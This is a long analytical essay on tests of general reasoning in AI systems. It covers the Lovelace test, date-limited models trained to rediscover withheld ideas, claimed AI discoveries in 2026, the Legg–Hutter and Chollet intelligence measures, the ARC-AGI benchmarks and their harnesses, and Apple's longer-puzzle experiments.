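$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_i n_i$$

If three evaluators see the first failure at 5, 8 and 11 constraints, the score is the mean, 8. Riedl describes this as the mean number of challenges passed, but that number is 7, because the score also counts the challenge that the system failed. There is no score at which a system counts as intelligent. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, finds the 2001 test rather abstract and notes that the revised one needs enormous human effort.

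The constraints rule out copying a whole story. If an evaluator picks ten constraints and has a thousand options for each, there are $10^{30}$ possible combinations, far more than the number of stories ever written. According to Riedl, no story-writing program could pass the test in 2014, but today's language models can write the story with the talking cat in seconds.

*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) says the revised test gives compelling evidence of intelligence when a machine does no worse than an average person. That is too generous if the constraints only list things the story must include. Romances, alien abductions and talking cats are all familiar, and so is the exercise of putting listed items into a story. A pass shows that the system can follow instructions and combine old elements in a new way, which the programs of 2014 could not do, but it shows much less about whether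 the system can solve unfamiliar kinds of problem. Evaluators can get better evidence by choosing constraints that interact. In a murder mystery where every alibi depends on another and only one suspect could be guilty, the writer has to work out how the alibis fit together. Similarly, a competent sonnet about spring would be weak evidence in Turing's test, but requiring the sonnet to meet several awkward and unusual demands would make the evidence stronger.

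### Withholding an idea

A more direct way to rule out copying is to keep an idea from a system and see whether the system comes up with it. Such an experiment has five steps:

1. Choose an idea that people did eventually reach, so that there is something to compare the answers with.
2. Train a system on text that leaves out the idea and everything that depends on it. The easiest way is to use only text from before a certain date.
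3. Question the system about later events to check that nothing has slipped through.
4. Give it the problem and the evidence that people had at the time, without wording that suggests the answer.
5. Compare its answers with the withheld idea, and count every attempt.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded an AGI. He has long wanted systems to invent hypotheses instead of just proving existing ones. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he contrasts playing Go at world-champion level with inventing Go. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed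 a test for consciousness with the same design, in which the system is not given human talk about inner experience.

A 1911 cut-off gives the system a considerable head start. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. In 1911 he calculated that gravity should bend starlight. Mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces. The system would still have to realise that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and find the equations that relate curvature to matter. That is an enormous step, but a 1904 cut-off would test much more.

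*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other known breakthroughs. The fairest version would let the system request experiments and have people supply the results of any that were feasible at the time, since scientists rarely make discoveries by reading alone.

In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026) argues that current models have no mechanism for abduction, which such a test requires. Abduction is forming a new hypothesis to explain the facts. He thinks models have mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and are rapidly mastering deduction (deriving consequences). His main example of abduction is general relativity, because there was so little data in which to find patterns. The best clue was a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which physicists could have explained in many other ways.

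Zahavy is probably right that nobody could have reached general relativity by compressing astronomical measurements. But a language model trained on the physics of 1911 would also learn from thought experiments, failed theories and arguments between physicists, much of which Einstein had too. We can't infer from the shortage of measurements what a model could do with this other material, which is a reason to run the test.

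Two designs avoid the expense of training a model from scratch. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing existing models on a recent discovery that they should not know about yet. This test can be used on the strongest systems, but suitable discoveries are rare, and each is usable only until developers train the next model. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and test whether models can reconstruct the solutions. A model may still recognise the discovery, however. The puzzle also gives the model the question, and deciding which question to ask is often the hardest part of science.

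### Models that stop at a date

Researchers have now built small language models that can take the test in its original form. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at ideas that came later, such as those in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but their announcement gives no results for this test.

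It does report a more modest test of whether a model that has never seen a computer program can learn to write one. The prompt included some example Python programs, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Their correct programs were all single simple lines or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

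Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Blind luck is unlikely, because a line of that length allows about 7,000 single-character changes. But a model that had only learned to vary the most likely places, such as signs and numbers, could find the right change well within 100 attempts. One success that the researchers picked as an illustration can't show which explanation is right. A set of problems in which the inverse needs several coordinated changes would be a better test.

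Failures by these models are also hard to interpret. The researchers trained a second model on web text, with the same design and amount of computation as talkie. On average, talkie did worse than this model on standard tests, even when questions that would have made no sense in 1930 were left out. The two did about equally well on language understanding and arithmetic. Part of the gap may come from poorly transcribed scans. In separate experiments, models trained on old books transcribed by conventional software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. If talkie fails to invent the helicopter, the cause could be garbled text or the model's small size.

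Size may be the harder limit to remove. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The systems now under debate are far stronger, and there may not be enough old writing to train an equivalent. If a date-limited model failed to discover relativity, that would therefore be very little evidence about them.

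A success would raise a different problem, because later text may have leaked into the training data. Levine and colleagues' own results show such leakage, although they describe models of this kind as free of contamination by construction. An earlier version of talkie could say that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The current version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in when a library catalogue gives the wrong date or a modern editor adds footnotes to an old book. Modern transcription software reads old print more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts.

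Later knowledge can also enter after the main training. To make talkie a better conversation partner, the researchers had a 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate its answers, and trained it towards higher ratings. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour anachronistic. After this training, the smaller version spoke in listicles. Another model, GPT-1900, has a similar problem. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model had seen some text from after 1900, so the developer started again from a stricter one. The planned training ends with reinforcement learning for discovery, which rewards a model for good answers. If the rewards favour answers that resemble modern physics, the model will gradually learn modern physics from them.

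If a filter meant to keep later text out of a model's training data missed a mention of Roosevelt's election, it may also have missed a footnote about curved space. Knowing who won an election doesn't help anyone invent general relativity, but one such footnote could be enough. Leakage therefore makes a success weaker evidence that the model reasons, while a failure despite leakage counts slightly more against the model than a failure without it.

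Hindsight can mislead the judges even without leaks. Suppose a model produces a sentence that sounds like relativity, by chance, once in every 1,000 answers. The probability that at least one of 5,000 answers will contain such a sentence is

$$1 - 0.999^{5{,}000} \approx 99.3\%$$

If a system makes many attempts at a theory, a judge who already knows the theory will recognise a sentence that matches it and may report a rediscovery. That result depends on the judge's knowledge unless the system can identify the good attempt itself, for instance by deriving the orbit of Mercury from it.

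### Inventing the subject matter

If old texts leak, experimenters can instead invent a subject that has no texts. A participant in a 2024 forum discussion about the generality of language models proposed this. The experimenter randomly generates a small domain with hidden laws and made-up words for the things in it. The model has to form hypotheses about the laws, choose experiments to test them, and state its conclusions, which the experimenter compares with the actual laws. Tests with unfamiliar board games use a similar idea, but in those the system usually has to win rather than explain what it has found.

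The number of experiments a model needs to find a law indicates how well it chooses them. Suppose the true law is one of a million candidates and each experiment gives a yes or a no. The best possible experiment halves the list, so about 20 are enough, since $2^{20}$ is a little over a million. A system whose experiments each eliminated only two or three candidates would need hundreds of thousands. Finding the law in 25 experiments would be good evidence that the system chose them well. But an ordinary program could also choose well if someone wrote out the million candidates in advance, so the test is most revealing when the model has to think of the candidates itself.

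A sceptic in the same discussion objected that arbitrary rules make no sense, and that making sense of things may be part of intelligence. The sceptic preferred to teach a system only addition, explain multiplication through addition and division through multiplication, and see how far it could get. This is impractical because nobody can train a leading model without showing it multiplication. The sceptic also suggested an easier test, in which testers pose known problems plainly, known problems in disguise, and new problems, to see how much of a model's difficulty comes from the strange wording. The proposer agreed to add a familiar problem for comparison, perhaps based on the gas laws.

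The proposer also hoped that both sides would agree in advance on what would count as good evidence. The sceptic was reluctant to promise anything, because so many people had chosen tests, such as chess, that later looked foolish. That worry is understandable, but without an agreement the standard of evidence can change after the results are known.

In an early pilot in January 2025, models had to discover a hidden rule about lists of whole numbers by proposing lists and learning whether each one fitted. Most did badly, though the best showed some promise. The pilot is a poor guide to current systems because those models are long out of date and number lists are not a new world. Even a full version would be limited, because the generator must build its laws from a stock of parts. A model could succeed by finding the right arrangement of those parts without forming a concept as new as curved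 space-time.

### The discoveries of 2026

The most natural test for new ideas is to ask a system for one that nobody has had. Several announcements in 2026 seem to describe systems producing such ideas. A discovery is evidence of general reasoning only if it is new, people did not steer the system to it, and search alone cannot explain it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, runs the test with the clearest record. Its FrontierMath Erdős set consists of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or about 3%, in a run with a fixed budget. Including the 66 failures makes the result more useful because it shows how often the system succeeded, which company announcements seldom do. People also have less room to steer the system in a standard run than in an open-ended collaboration, although people still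 chose the problems.

Calling a problem "open" only means that nobody involved knows of a solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing them, pointed out that the model had found existing papers with solutions he hadn't known about. This was a useful literature search, but the ideas were not new. Any solution to an open problem needs to be checked against the existing literature before it counts as a new idea.

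OpenAI has made much larger claims for a model it has not released. In September 2026 it announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

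Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. OpenAI concedes that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof removes nearly all doubt that the conclusion follows, but it doesn't show that the formal statement matches the English summary, or that the result is new or interesting. Specialists have to judge those things, and they have had almost no time so far.

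The Navier–Stokes claim may take especially long to settle. The most famous question about the equations is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer, but pays only if mathematicians still accept the solution two years after publication. By that standard, an answer from September 2026 could not be settled before autumn 2028.

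Search alone cannot explain results like these if the proofs are long, because the system also needs very good guesses about what to try next. A system can make a great many attempts if a computer that checks proofs perfectly rejects the bad ones. But for a proof with 50 steps and 20 plausible moves at each, blind search would face $20^{50}$, or about $10^{65}$, possible proofs, which no computer could get through. If good guesses cut the choice to an average of 1.2 moves at each step, only about 9,000 remain. Making such guesses is a large part of what mathematicians mean by reasoning.

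Sceptics have a stronger objection than the one about search. A model may have learned to guess well by practising on mathematics, where a computer can mark millions of attempts. Computers can't mark answers this way in history, law or most of everyday life. A model could therefore reason superbly in mathematics but much less well elsewhere, and its reasoning would then not be general. Even within science, Hassabis sets a higher bar. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he thinks that solving an equation or a conjecture is not enough, and that groundbreaking new conjectures are needed. Solving the Erdős problems or the Hodge conjecture would not meet that bar, because people came up with those questions.

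In biology, the main issue is how much people steered the model. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that Anthropic credited Claude with a part in discovering the enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen disputes how much of the discovery was Claude's. According to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group says it had studied the enzyme system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

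If the group is right, at least part of the idea may have reached Claude in conversation. Removing documents from the training data would not prevent this unusual kind of contamination. Claude could still have contributed something important, such as a connection that the biologists had missed. Comparing the group's dated notes with complete records of Claude's conversations would show how much it contributed. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the enzyme system is weak evidence that an AI system can originate a scientific idea. AI systems' research on AI needs the same records, but it is further complicated because the systems may be improving their successors.

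### Most people would fail

Hardly anyone has discovered a theory like general relativity, solved an Erdős problem or identified a new enzyme system, yet nearly everyone can reason. A system that has made no such discovery could therefore still be capable of general reasoning, although making one may come close to being sufficient evidence of it.

A success can be much stronger evidence for general reasoning than a failure is against it. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 general reasoners would make a certain discovery, but only one in 10 million other systems would. A success would then have a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and would raise a 20% probability of general reasoning to about 99.6%. A failure would lower it only to 19.998%. However, an undetected leak could make other systems 1,000 times more likely to succeed, and a success would then be no evidence of general reasoning.

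Defenders of discovery tests can answer that the fair comparison for an AI system may be a whole scientific community, because the system has been trained on more text than any scientist could read and its owners can run a great many copies day and night. A community that large, with access to nearly everything in print, ought to discover something important fairly often. It is reasonable to demand the same of an AI system, and this explains why Hassabis, who wants AGI to match everything human minds can do, uses Einstein as the standard. But the demand requires exceptional ability as well as generality. Someone who wants to know only whether a system reasons generally should prefer problems that are new to everyone but that an ordinary person could solve.

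## Can learning an unfamiliar task show that a system reasons?

In early 2023, a forum participant commenting on *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* proposed a test built on a new game, a problem that nobody has met before but that an ordinary person could solve. He believed that general intelligence is all or nothing, so that a system either can work out new methods for any kind of problem or falls far short of that. Another participant asked what observation could prove him wrong.

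He borrowed his answer from an earlier prediction about GPT-4. In this test, someone invents or finds a board game about as complex as chess that the model has never seen, and explains the rules in words, perhaps with pictures. He expected a model without general intelligence to play worse than an average person learning the game the same way. The original prediction made an exception for models trained on tens of thousands of artificial board games, because one more such game would hardly be new to them.

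The condition "in the same way" is important. One reader of the original prediction asked how many humans could learn and play chess from conversation alone. Probably not many could, so a fair test would either give the person only text or give the model a board.

A much smaller game can also be informative. In 2023 someone gave GPT-4 a game with four pebbles on a two-by-two grid. Each player in turn removes one pebble or two neighbouring ones, and whoever takes the last pebble wins. GPT-4's answer was that the first player can always win, but it is the second player who can. If the first player takes one pebble, the second takes the one diagonally opposite. The two that remain aren't neighbours, so the first player can take only one of them, and the second takes the last. If the first player takes two, the second takes the other two. The mistake is good evidence that GPT-4 had not worked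 the game out, though it isn't evidence about current models.

### How different is different enough?

The proposer doubted his own test because, to be sure that the model wasn't just adapting something familiar, he would have to say how complex the game must be and how different from every known game. He didn't expect to be confident in any such measure, since nobody knows in which directions models generalise easily.

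OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites a demonstration in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ends. The model had never seen the game, but it had very probably read a great deal about the original Slay the Spire. Nobody has a scale for judging whether a sequel is different enough to count as unfamiliar.

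A partial remedy is to compare how well a model plays a familiar game and an invented one. *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* set up this comparison for four generations of OpenAI models, including GPT-5, using chess, Go and an invented chess variant called Fantastical Chess. A model that relies on remembered openings should lose more of its strength in the invented game than a model that looks ahead. People also lose strength in an unfamiliar game, so a model's drop should be judged against theirs.

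The proposer named two alternatives. He would be convinced if a system founded a new scientific field, without human steering, as a step towards solving some other problem, but he admitted that this bar is far too high. He really hoped for internal evidence, which researchers would get by defining general intelligence formally and then looking for it in the model's computations. Until then, he did not expect any mixture of successes and failures by a language model to change his mind, a position that gives behavioural tests almost no weight.

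### Averaging over every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already found a way round the problem of choosing a game in 2007, which was to use all of them. They defined the intelligence of an agent as its average success across every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing each action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment $\mu$ returns an observation and a reward after each action, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score.

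An environment of complexity 3 has a weight of $2^{-3}$, or 1/8, while one of complexity 10 has a weight of $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024. Success in the simple environment therefore counts 128 times as much. But there can be many more environments of complexity 10, and 128 of them would have the same total weight as the simple one.

An agent can't prepare for this measure by memorising answers, which is its great advantage, because there are infinitely many environments. But the weights fall so fast as environments get more complex that most of what people call intelligence barely affects the score. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, chess would have a weight of about $10^{-301}$. Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent that learns well in all the simple environments must have good general methods, which would also help it with chess. That is plausible, but the score would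 not show whether it was true.

Nobody can compute the score, either. If someone finds a 50-bit program that simulates an environment, the environment's complexity, $K$, is at most 50 bits. To show that it is exactly 50, they would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run for a very long time without producing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. In general, people can find upper limits on $K$ but not its exact value.

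A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more precisely on the reference machine that runs it. Switching machines changes $K$ by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a change of just 10 bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any agent a computer could run, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. On that machine, the shortest programs describe worlds that reward exactly what the agent does and punish everything else forever. Even an agent that never does anything would score near the maximum on a suitable machine. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of machine, for which the theory gives no rule, so the problem of defining "different enough" remains as the problem of choosing a machine.

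José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to make the idea usable in 2010. Their test, which AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists among the more general proposals, draws interactive environments from a generator and suits agents of very different speeds and abilities. They replaced $K$ with a computable measure that also counts running time. They also balanced the rewards so that random behaviour earns nothing on average, and let the examiner stop at any moment with a rough score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. But in a 2011 trial of a simplified version, people scored about the same as Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm that nobody considers generally intelligent. Either the sampled environments were too simple or people's other abilities gave them no advantage there. Either way, the test failed to distinguish people from Q-learning, which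 it should have done easily.

### Skill per unit of experience

François Chollet set out his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. His measure divides skill by the knowledge and practice that the system needed to get it. In simplified form:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

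Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new game, and both start with 20 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 5 units of practice and the other needs 230. A simplified version of Chollet's formula divides skill by the sum of knowledge and practice, which is 25 for the first system and 250 for the second. By this measure, the first is ten times as intelligent on this task. Chollet's full formula measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

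How to apply the formula to a language model trained on much of the web is also unclear. That enormous amount of text belongs in the denominator whether it counts as prior knowledge or as experience, so a strict reading of the formula would give the model a poor score even if it learned every new game as fast as a person. Chollet designed his benchmarks to avoid this problem by making most knowledge useless. They rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and that a shape can have an inside.

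### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1 appeared with Chollet's paper. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one task, the first grid has green outlines on a black background. In the second, every black cell enclosed by green has turned yellow. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid with different outlines. The tasks contain no words or numbers, and each has its own rule.

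The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its launch paper for the third version, also gives the history of the first two. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks with a program that blindly tried combinations of hand-written operations, so at least that share of the tasks did not require general reasoning. Ordinary language models did badly however large they became. Language models first made rapid progress in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

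ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with tasks that need several steps of reasoning. They take people about 300 seconds on average, up from 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* records that GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% at $1.90 per task. It also questions the human baseline that models had just passed, since as few as two out of nine people found the intended solution. Because the human average is low, beating it is less impressive than "surpassed humans" suggests.

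ARC Prize came to distrust high scores on both versions. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Each private task would still be new, but the model would have practised on so many similar puzzles that it hardly needed to adapt. *ARC-AGI-3* shows that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was very familiar with the format. The puzzles reach a model as grids of whole numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt didn't include the colour code, yet the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its working. It is unclear from this how much that familiarity raised its score.

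### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third version replaces puzzles with small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. One game, for example, begins as a maze and then adds guards and moving patrols. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

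To decide whether games were "different enough", the designers checked whether one program could solve both games in a pair while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were too similar. This is a practical version of Legg and Hutter's complexity measure, using actual programs instead of the shortest possible ones. The designers also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. There are 25 public games, which are deliberately easier, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition.

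ARC Prize scores a system by how many actions it needs compared with people who are playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system takes $a$, then

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\right)$$

An unfinished level scores zero, and thinking costs nothing because only moves in the game count. (The formula in the launch paper squares the ratio after applying the cap, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the current documentation caps the score itself.) Later levels get more weight. Here is an invented game with five levels:

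| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 4.75 out of 15, so the system scores 31.7% even though it finished four of the five levels. If it had finished all five using twice as many actions as the human, it would have scored only 25%. Without the last level, it could score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, for the game, however efficient it was on the others.

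"Humans can solve 100% of the environments" means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person scores 100%. The human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. Squaring also lowers the scores of uneven players. Someone who alternates between taking twice as many actions as the baseline and half as many gets level scores of 0.25 and 1.15, which average 0.70. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The forum user momom2 adds that the human baseline may be close to optimal in one game and far from it in another, so the same score can represent different achievements.

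### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, its human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, The Decoder reported. One unusually efficient run could therefore set the standard for a level, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. On 14 April, ARC Prize switched the baseline to the median player and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Scores rose only slightly. The table gives results on the semi-private games, with the launch score as revised in April.

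| 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

In a game with six levels, a system that finishes only the tutorial, at human speed, earns 1/21 of the points, or 4.8%. Opus 4.6's average score was about what it would have earned by doing this in one game out of ten. Its low score was therefore mostly due to unfinished levels rather than slow play.

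Simple programs had done better in an earlier trial. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize ran a preview competition with three hidden games, and the winning entry scored 12.58%. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried as many of those as it could. The preview games were different from the final set, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a system can score about 10% with little general reasoning.

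According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when it ran at its highest reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter harness. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. Blind search can't explain these results because it would take far more actions than a person does.

ARC Prize had also predicted that action efficiency would still separate people from AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games. It has acknowledged that this was wrong. Sceptics should make predictions of this kind, and the failure of this one should count in favour of the systems.

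### Why the harness mattered so much

ARC Prize kept its harness plain. The model received the grid, replied with an action and could carry forward any notes in its reply. *ARC-AGI-3* justifies this choice with a trial of a harness that Duke University researchers had built around three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that specially built harnesses mostly measure their builders' intelligence.

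By July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* included reported scores of 99% and more on the public games from coding agents that build a program to model each game. Frontier models in the plain harness scored far lower on the semi-private games. The public games are easier and anyone can study them, so ARC Prize doesn't treat high scores on them as evidence of progress towards AGI.

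OpenAI objected to the official harness discarding the private reasoning its models do before each move. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids, far fewer than the number of moves in a long game.

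OpenAI therefore turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games. The human testers were allowed to remember their thoughts between moves, and a person who forgot them all, apart from a few written notes, would play badly too.

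ARC Prize has since adopted both approaches. Its Standard harness lets the model choose what notes to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six levels of reasoning effort, so the headline figure is not just one lucky run. In the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning set to "none" in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

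TNW's headline goes too far, though. The adapter can preserve a good idea about how a game works, but the model has to produce it first. The 99.9% figure is the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because the conditions are closer to those of the human testers, while 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other models. TNW compared 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

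The Standard harness has some merit even as a test of reasoning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed memory among the abilities that the new games would require, and deciding what to write down is part of using memory well. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports complaints that the adapter is proprietary. Outsiders can't read the reasoning it preserves, so they have less evidence of how Astra solved a game.

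### What a near-perfect score leaves open

When ARC-AGI-3 was new, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, Semafor reported. ARC Prize still thinks so, but it does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, whereas outside the games goals are often vague and the rules can change. ARC Prize says it warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing Astra's results.

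A more awkward possibility is that Astra may have been trained on similar games. A developer could generate huge numbers of small games with hidden rules and train a model on them, much as ARC Prize suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. Astra would then be good at one broad kind of task, working out small grid games, and the likelihood ratio of its score would be much lower. Outsiders can't rule this out because OpenAI controls the training data. The fully private games wouldn't settle the question either, because a model that runs only on its owner's servers can't enter the competition that uses them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes that competition, in which entries run on a single graphics processor without internet access.

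Astra's behaviour during the games is some evidence against mere recall. It wrote notes in its own shorthand for objects, controls and plans. In a separate run with a harness that let it execute code, it approached the maze game by writing a program to navigate, then added one for combat and another for the patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. A model could have learned this general procedure from practice, but the details had to fit a game it hadn't seen. If practice on many games gives a system a procedure that works on new ones, dismissing the result as "only training" becomes less convincing, since people learn general methods through practice too. It remains unclear how far beyond grid games the procedure works.

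Researchers also disagree about what the games measure. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* holds that success on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception, not planning. Models usually receive the grid as text, while people see coloured shapes, so a model could fail because it never recognised an object. That would make the low scores of early 2026 weaker evidence of poor reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* cites the Duke trial to argue the opposite, because a good strategy was enough to raise Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% with the same kind of input. But a result from one game doesn't show that the same is true of the others, and Opus 4.6 still scored 0% on another game with the same harness.

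The score also leaves out financial cost, which matters for some purposes. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, which is the kind of efficiency Chollet's definition refers to, but it cost about 27 times as much.

### Longer and disguised puzzles

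Inventing new games is slow, so some researchers instead alter puzzles that models already know. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a team at Apple made familiar puzzles longer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 need 1,023, but the rule for finding the next move stays the same.

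Models that reason at length did well on medium-sized puzzles but solved almost none once the puzzles grew large enough. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to reason less, though they had room to continue. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. The Apple team saw this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to follow a procedure, since a person who understood the method could in principle keep applying it indefinitely.

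Critics quickly replied that the test measured the ability to produce long outputs rather than the ability to reason. The models had to write out every move within a limited output length. If a move takes about ten tokens, a 13-disk solution needs some 82,000 tokens, more than the models could produce. When critics asked for a short program that would generate the moves, models could write one. This objection holds for the longest puzzles, but models were already failing at ten disks, where the solution needs only about 10,000 tokens.

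Small errors may explain much of the rest. A system that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36% of the time, since $0.999^{1{,}023} \approx 0.36$. At 99% per move, the chance falls to about 1 in 29,000. People who understand the Tower of Hanoi perfectly also make mistakes when writing out a thousand moves by hand. A long puzzle therefore tests stamina and accuracy at least as much as understanding.

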